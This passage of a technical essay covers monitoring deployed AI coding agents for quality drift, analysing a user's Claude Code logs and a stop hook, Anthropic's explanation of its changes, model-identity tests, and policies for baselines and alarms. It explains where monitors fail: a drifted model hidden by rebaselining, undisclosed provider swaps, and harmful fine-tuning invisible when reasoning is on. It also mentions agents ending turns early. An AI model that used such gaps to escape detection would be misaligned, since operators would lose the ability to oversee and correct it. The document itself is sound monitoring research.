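| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

These signals are easy to collect, and they all moved in the direction users described. The interruptions are especially useful because they directly record Vanik stopping the agent and don't depend on a rule that only approximates good working habits.

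Most of the fall in files read per edit came more than two weeks before the first change in Anthropic's account, which makes the timing awkward for both sides. The agent read 6.3 and then 5.2 files per edit in the two full weeks from 2 February, but only 2.8 in the week of 16 February. After that, the weekly figure stayed between 1.6 and 3.2.

Part of the explanation may be a new model. Cherny replied that Opus 4.6 launched with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and that this became the default on 9 February. Vanik's healthy period runs to 12 February, so much of it probably predates that change. He estimates that a typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to about 720 in late February. A new model that thinks differently could read fewer files without doing worse work. The later rise in interruptions suggests that something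 did get worse, but it doesn't show that the decline began in February.

The baseline was also small, at about 1,160 edits (its 72 unread edits were 6.2% of the total), compared with roughly 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Vanik had lost most of his January logs, which could have shown whether early February was typical. His work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. With less supervision and different code, the same agent might well have scored differently.

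### The stop hook

Vanik also built a monitor that acted during the session. It was a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent is about to end its turn. The hook compared the agent's last message with more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue". If even one matched, it blocked the stop and told the agent to carry on. It could do this only once per turn, to avoid an endless loop.

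The write-up reports 173 matches after 8 March and none before as evidence of a sudden decline. But Vanik added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the earlier count may be zero only because the hook didn't exist yet. Running the same phrases over the February logs would give a proper baseline. The counts by category add up to 149 and the counts by day to 176, and neither matches the reported 173. The daily counts also aren't divided by the number of sessions, so the peak of 43 on 18 March could partly be due to more sessions that day.

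Phrase matching also raises false alarms. The hook flagged any mention of an existing bug as an excuse, because Vanik's rules were based on the assumption that all tests passed before the agent started. In the replies to bcherny, one user described a similar rule and insisted that such bugs never existed beforehand. Another replied that Claude had correctly identified several existing bugs in his own projects.

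### What Anthropic's account confirms

Anthropic's explanation supports the main complaint. Quality did fall for some users from early March, and two of the three causes reduced the reasoning available to the model, as Vanik had argued. The developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were based on real problems but that the models themselves were not to blame. Most of Vanik's March data can reflect only the effort change, because the bug appeared on 26 March, a week before his logs end, and the word limits came two weeks after they end.

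Vanik's write-up links the decline to Anthropic hiding the model's reasoning from users, but this central claim about the cause is unconfirmed. The rollout went from 1.5% of reasoning blocks on 5 March to all of them by 12 March. Cherny replied that the change affected only the interface, not the model's thinking. The timing doesn't show who is right, because the rollout began a day after the effort change. Vanik's own estimates also show reasoning getting shorter before any of it was hidden.

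The write-up also suggests that Anthropic rationed thinking at busy times, though its data give little reason to think that load caused the decline. The gap between the best and worst hours of the day grew from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold, but the best hour is based on only 13 blocks of reasoning and the second best on 50. Without those two hours, the gap is again about 2.6-fold. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

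### Would a benchmark have caught it?

By spring, MarginLab was testing Opus 4.6. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, its limits were ±13.8 points for 50 runs, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. The binomial formula gives about ±5.2 and ±2.6 for the last two, so those tighter published limits would raise slightly more false alarms than intended if the runs were independent.

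The effort change lasted 34 days, so a tracker like this could have detected it if the tracker used the default settings and the loss was large enough. It would have been unlikely to detect the 3-point drop from the word limits, because the 200 runs it would complete in four days give a much wider margin of about ±6.9 points. It would not detect the reasoning bug at any sample size unless its sessions sat idle for an hour, and there is no reason to build such a pause into an automated benchmark.

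Users saw more of these conditions, but they also adapted. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, a discussion of Laurenzo's issue, StanAngeloff reported adding more and more instructions for the agent since about mid-March. Such workarounds can keep the quality of finished work steady while the agent needs more help to produce it.

Benchmark tracking continued after April. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plotted daily scores for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 90% intervals. Even if an agent's true pass rate never changed, about 9 or 10 of 95 such intervals would miss it by chance, so a few unusual days are weak evidence of a new decline.

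### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic restored high effort as the default and set a still higher default for Opus 4.7. It also promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to evaluate every change to the system prompt on each model. It will give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when given the necessary code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

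For changes that might reduce intelligence, Anthropic will also use longer trial periods and gradual rollouts. A gradual rollout lets it compare users with and without a change over the same days, but a drop confined to certain sessions is hard to detect if it compares all of them. In the earlier example, where the bug lowers overall success by one point, Anthropic would need about 38,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at a 5% false alarm rate. If it compared only sessions that had been idle for an hour, it would need about 100 in each group.

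## Can a monitor tell a deliberate operator change from model drift?

Anthropic made all three Claude Code changes deliberately but did not intend the harm they caused, so a deliberate change can also make the work worse. When behaviour shifts, the operator therefore has to ask separately what caused the shift and whether the work got worse. PITMonitor raises the same alarm whether calibration improves or worsens, so the alarm alone doesn't show whether quality fell. Finding the cause is even harder, because the telemetry may not contain the answer.

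### The argument from behaviour alone

The argument that no threshold can settle the cause has three premises.

1. The monitor's only input is telemetry. It has no record of who changed the prompt, tools, settings or model.
2. An operator change and a decline can produce the same telemetry.
3. A threshold turns telemetry into an alarm by a fixed rule, so the same telemetry always gives the same result.

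Suppose an operator tells a coding agent to run the tests after every edit, and tool calls per session rise by 12%. An agent that has started making careless edits and has to rerun the tests more often could also make 12% more calls. A 10% threshold raises an alarm in both cases, and a 15% threshold raises one in neither.

More elaborate rules have the same problem. If both causes produce identical telemetry, the alarm rate for declines equals the alarm rate for operator changes at every threshold, and the ROC curve is the diagonal of random flagging. Bayes' rule shows where the answer would have to come from:

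odds of decline after the telemetry = [P(telemetry | decline) / P(telemetry | operator change)] × odds of decline before it.

When the ratio in brackets is 1, the telemetry does not change the odds. An operator who knows from a source outside the monitor that a new prompt went live that morning already has reason to suspect the prompt.

An operator can remove premise 1 by giving the monitor other information, and premise 3 is true of any fixed rule. Premise 2 needs evidence, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some. It tests whether an interface still serves the advertised model by asking the model to pick from fixed options, such as letters or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts. The test then compares the frequency of each option with its frequency in a stored record of 1,000 answers per prompt.

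Miao and colleagues ran the test on four models while changing only the configuration, in up to 26 ways. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at least 69% of audits, but it often rejected the other three models after some of these changes. After moderate changes, such as asking for answers in JSON, it accepted DeepSeek Flash at most 1% of the time. They conclude that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a substituted model from added tools, retrieval or other changes in serving. Their method can also name the most likely substitute, but it picks the best fit from a list of models, so it would name a model even if the real cause were a new prompt.

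### Changes with a recognisable shape

Premise 2 doesn't hold for every pair of causes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a case where the tokens an interface returned changed but their probabilities did not. They attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because a change to the model itself would normally change the probabilities too. Extra signals can also separate the two coding agents above. If the new instruction is the only cause, the test failure rate should stay level or drop, whereas careless edits should raise it.

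A sharp step is limited evidence of a deliberate change. Releases cause steps, but so do broken tools, and *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) notes that some shifts in model behaviour are abrupt. A deliberate change can also look like slow drift. If a new prompt lengthens output by 10% and the operator gives it to another tenth of users each week, the average length rises by about 1% of its original value each week for ten weeks.

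The shape of a shift can therefore rule out some causes, but it rarely leaves only one. A step on the day of a release is much stronger evidence of its cause. If there was one release in 60 days, an unrelated step would fall on that day about 1 time in 60. But the operator needs the release date to make that comparison, and the telemetry doesn't include it.

### Who made the change, and who knew?

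"Deliberate" also depends on whose decision it was. A change that the provider planned for months can reach the operator as unexplained drift.

| Source of the change | Example | Who usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, through the normal release process | A new system prompt | The operator's whole team |
| Operator's staff, outside that process | A safety setting switched off during an incident and never restored | One engineer |
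| Provider | New weights or serving software behind the same model name | The provider |
| Users | Harder tasks, or their own standing instructions | Each user, who may not think of it as a change |
| Nobody in particular | A messier codebase, or a growing store of notes | Nobody |

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers update weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that applications call. Its main example is a study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, supposedly without a version change. But the log-probability study points out that the GPT-4 study compared explicitly different versions, so the example shows how much an update can change but doesn't show that the update was silent.

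Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a better example. Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which the provider can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### What drifts when the weights are frozen?

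A model's weights don't wear out. If the weights, settings and serving software all stay fixed, the model's chance of each response to a given input stays fixed too. Its overall behaviour is

P(behaviour) = Σ P(input) × P(behaviour | input),

summed over all inputs, so only a change in the inputs can shift it. Inputs include everything in the context, such as the user's request, earlier steps, stored notes, the contents of the repository and the results of tool calls. An agent that does worse in an increasingly messy codebase has declined in a sense that matters to its users, although the model is the same as before.

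Operators of hosted models can rarely confirm that the serving setup has not changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. The same model can also behave differently across providers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and found detectable differences in 14. It attributes these to quantisation and to differences in kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic.

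"Model drift" in a hosted agent is therefore usually a change in inputs or a change somebody made without telling the operator. For setting alarms, it is useful to distinguish shifts by whether a declared change explains them. The operator needs information from outside the telemetry to do this.

### A dated change log

The easiest outside information to collect is a record of what changed, when, and who changed it. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends keeping prompts, safety settings and tool permissions under version control and reviewing changes to them as you would code. It also recommends taking regular snapshots of the configuration in development, testing and production, and alerting on any difference that no approved change explains. The snapshots catch changes nobody logged, such as an experimental setting that an engineer forgot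 to reverse.

To use the log, the operator estimates when the behaviour changed, for instance from the last day a CUSUM was at zero, and looks for entries near that date. This works poorly when the log has many entries, because some will fall near the date by coincidence. If the estimate could be off by three days either way and operator changes happen at random times, three changes a week give a 95% chance that at least one falls within the seven-day window by coincidence. One change a month gives a 21% chance. A team that releases every day will nearly always find a release in the window, whether or not it caused the shift, so it needs a more precise date or a test that reverses the suspected change.

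The log also lacks any change the provider doesn't announce. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 model endpoints (the addresses that serve a model) every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could directly confirm one of them from a public changelog, which showed that Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two others might relate to another entry in the same changelog. In the earlier log-probability study, the team monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

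### Test tasks under a pinned configuration

An operator can also run the same set of tasks at regular intervals with the prompt, tools, settings and model version held constant, so that live prompt changes and new kinds of user request can't affect the results. If live behaviour shifts and the test results don't, a change by the provider is a less likely cause. If both shift, the operator should suspect the model, the way it is served, or the tools that the tests share with live work.

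*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set, and offers a simple measure of change:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)).

Here g is the kind of outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The operator can use values above zero to find requests to inspect, but they aren't failures in themselves, because the new version's outcome may be better. The measure misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, because both count as answering, so *RADE* pairs it with a correctness check.

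The measure also needs a reference value, because even an unchanged agent can respond differently to the same request. If an agent answers a request 90% of the time and declines 10%, two runs of the same version disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If an update lowers the answering rate to 80%, disagreement with the old version rises only to 26%. An operator who assumed that an unchanged agent would score zero would greatly overestimate the change.

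Kaplan compares two samples from the same model before comparing samples from different models. He also measures how the test responds to known amounts of change. When the test finds nothing, he reports how large a change it could have missed, which is often large. If an agent passes about 60% of 200 tasks in each of two runs, and the analysis treats the runs as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about 9.6 percentage points, so the test could find "no significant change" despite a serious decline.

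Kaplan's main experiment shows how a pinned setting can hide drift. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same whether the advice was three-quarters harmful or entirely correct. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who pinned the tests to full reasoning but ran the live agent with less could miss such a change. A single score averaged over all the questions would also have hidden it, because the shift was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Kaplan induced this drift on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often provider updates cause similar drift.

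Benchmarks are also weak evidence of whether a provider has swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a quantised substitute can score close enough to the original to be hard to distinguish, especially when cost limits the number of test runs. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a lower score could come from a higher temperature or a different model.

### An unchanged comparison group

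During a staged release, such as the gradual rollouts that Anthropic promised, the operator can randomly assign sessions to the old or new configuration and compare the two groups. A provider update or a shift in users' tasks should affect both groups, so the difference between them measures the effect of the operator's change.

The comparison assumes that outside changes affect both groups equally. That assumption fails if a provider update causes trouble only with the new prompt. The groups can also influence each other. If agents with the new prompt write longer notes in a shared repository, agents with the old prompt will read them and may start to write longer notes too, which shrinks the measured difference.

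The early stages of a rollout provide little evidence when they include few sessions. If session length has a standard deviation of 400 tokens and only 20 sessions get the new prompt in the first week, their average length is typically off by 89 tokens. Once every session has the new configuration, there are no current sessions on the old one to compare against, so an operator who wants to keep the comparison has to leave some sessions on the old version.

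### Tests of model identity

An operator can check for provider changes specifically by testing whether an interface still serves the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem as comparing two samples of text, one from the interface and the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same interface at an earlier date. An earlier sample from the interface suits closed models, since operators have no copy of them.

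Their statistic compares the similarity of outputs within each sample to the similarity between samples:

distance = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

The test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token or character. The distance between two sets of samples is close to zero if they come from the same model. With about ten responses to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% in simulations of quantisation, watermarking and similar changes. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

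Later tests differ mainly in the access they need.

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a local copy of the model to rank the interface's responses among the copy's own. This limits it to models that the operator can run.
- *DiFR* (2025) compares output tokens with those a trusted copy produces from the same random seed, which removes most of the variation due to chance.
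- Log-probability tracking sends a single letter and compares the probabilities of the first token that comes back. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for the 2024 test, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach returned the necessary probabilities.
- The 2026 successor from the same group needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then make one of them disappear.
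- IRIS, the method from Zhang and colleagues, asks for random numbers or strings. It can estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, to within 0.04 for models it has already sampled.

An operator should run such tests without the agent's own prompt and tools, so that the operator's changes can't affect the result and a rejection points to a change on the provider's side. This avoids the confusion in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, though it doesn't distinguish new weights from new serving software.

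A rejection also doesn't mean that the model got worse. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on a coding benchmark (R² of 0.39). The most sensitive tests can detect a single step of further training, which may not affect an agent's work. A daily test at the 5% level would reject an unchanged model about 18 times a year.

A model can also change and still pass a first-token test. The log-probability study acknowledges that a provider could change how readily a model ends its response without affecting the first token. An operator investigating a change in output length could therefore see the model pass the test even if the provider had caused the change.

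### A prompt change that lengthens output by 18%

Suppose an agent's output averages 1,000 tokens per session, with a standard deviation of 400. The operator writes a new prompt that asks for a short explanation of each edit. In a trial on 100 test tasks, the prompt lengthens output by 10%, so the operator declares an expected average of 1,100. Over the next two weeks, 400 live sessions with the new prompt average 1,180 tokens.

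The live average of 1,180 tokens is 80 tokens, or 7.3%, above the expected 1,100. To test whether chance could explain this unexplained excess, the operator has to account for error in both the trial and the live average. The live average has a standard error of 400/√400 = 20 tokens. If the trial ran both prompts on the same tasks, and the difference per task had a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the standard error of the expected effect is 15 tokens. The combined error is √(20² + 15²) = 25 tokens, so the excess is 3.2 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. If the trial had used different tasks for the two prompts, its standard error would be 57 tokens and the combined error would be 60. The same excess would then be only 1.3 standard errors, which could plausibly be chance.

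Automatic rebaselining would hide all of this because it treats the sessions after the release as the new normal, just as a rolling baseline absorbs slow drift.

| Reference | Expected tokens | Observed tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 1,000 | 1,180 | 18% |
| Original baseline plus declared effect | 1,100 | 1,180 | 7.3% |
| Automatic new baseline | 1,180 | 1,180 | 0% |

Unexplained changes can build up over several releases. If the operator changes the prompt every month and each new baseline absorbs an unexplained 2% increase in output length, output after a year will be 27% longer than the declared changes can account for, even though no single month would look alarming.

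The operator should keep a frozen copy of the original baseline beside the new baseline. Multiplying that copy by each declared effect in turn keeps the running total visible.

Suppose the operator had kept another 400 sessions on the old prompt during the same two weeks and run the pinned test tasks to find the source of the extra 7.3%.

| Live sessions on the old prompt | Pinned tasks on the old prompt | Most likely source of the excess |
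|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The new prompt has a larger effect than the trial suggested |
| Up 7% | Up 7% | The model, its serving or a shared tool |
| Up 7% | No change | Users' tasks or other live inputs |

If the live sessions on the old prompt rose to an average of 1,070 tokens, the new prompt raised the average by about 10% (1,180 / 1,070), as declared, and the rest of the increase came from something that affected both groups. If the old-prompt sessions stayed at 1,000, nothing has drifted, and the operator underestimated the new prompt's effect. Sessions on the new prompt average 1,180 tokens in both cases, so a monitor that receives data only from those sessions can't distinguish the two.

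### When to accept a new baseline

Narayanan and Nagaraj require a new baseline after every provider release, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. They point out that a provider's release doesn't go through the operator's own change process, so nothing else would prompt the operator to check the baseline. Their rule prevents meaningless comparisons between models, but only when the operator learns of the release. It should also apply only to the baseline that sets the alarm, not to the frozen original.

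Frequent rebaselining also weakens statistical guarantees. Gao, whose audit of activation monitors supplied the calibration sample sizes, notes that the guarantee for a certified threshold doesn't cover a series of later redeployments. If an operator sets 12 thresholds in a year, each from separate runs and with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one exceeds its false-alarm budget could be as high as 46%.

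A frozen baseline also becomes outdated. After a year, users may bring different tasks, and the provider may have withdrawn the old model. While the old model is still available, the operator can run the old and new configurations side by side on current tasks and record the difference. This difference links the two baselines as a declared effect does, but it is measured rather than forecast.

### Alarms during a declared change

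Operators can suppress alarms during a declared change, keep every alarm on, or allow alarms only when behaviour goes beyond the declared effect. In the output-length example, the operator declared an effect on length but not on tool errors.

| Policy | Output up 10% | Output up 18% | Tool errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress alarms | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Keep every alarm on | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
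| Alarm on the excess | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Suppressing alarms after a release is the worst default, because new faults are most likely to appear then. An operator who changes something every month and suppresses alarms for two weeks each time also has no alarms for nearly half the year. Suppression makes sense only briefly, for example while a deployment restarts the agent and the telemetry is incomplete.

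Keeping every alarm on is safe but wasteful. The expected rise of 100 tokens is five standard errors of the two-week average, so nearly every successful release of this kind would set off an alarm. Engineers would learn to dismiss the alarms that follow a release, including the one for 18%.

A monitor that alarms on the excess still raises the useful alarms, and a more precise trial makes it more sensitive. With a limit of three combined standard errors, the threshold for average length is 1,100 + 3 × 25 = 1,175 tokens, so an average of 1,180 triggers the alarm. With the less precise trial, the threshold would be about 1,280, and the same average would not trigger it.

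This policy depends on honest forecasts. If an operator declares that output will lengthen by "10 to 20%", no change within that range will raise an alarm. The operator should therefore write down the expected effect on each signal before the release, and keep the usual threshold for every signal not on the list. Even then, an error in the forecast can hide a fault. Suppose the operator declares a 10% increase in length. If the prompt lengthens output by 15% while a fault shortens it by 4%, the net increase is still close to 10%.

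The effect an operator declares can also be harmful. Anthropic expected lower reasoning effort to reduce intelligence somewhat, and an alarm that fired only when the drop exceeded the declared effect would have missed that loss. Operators therefore need a separate minimum for the quality of finished work, and declaring a change shouldn't lower that minimum unless they also decide the loss is acceptable.
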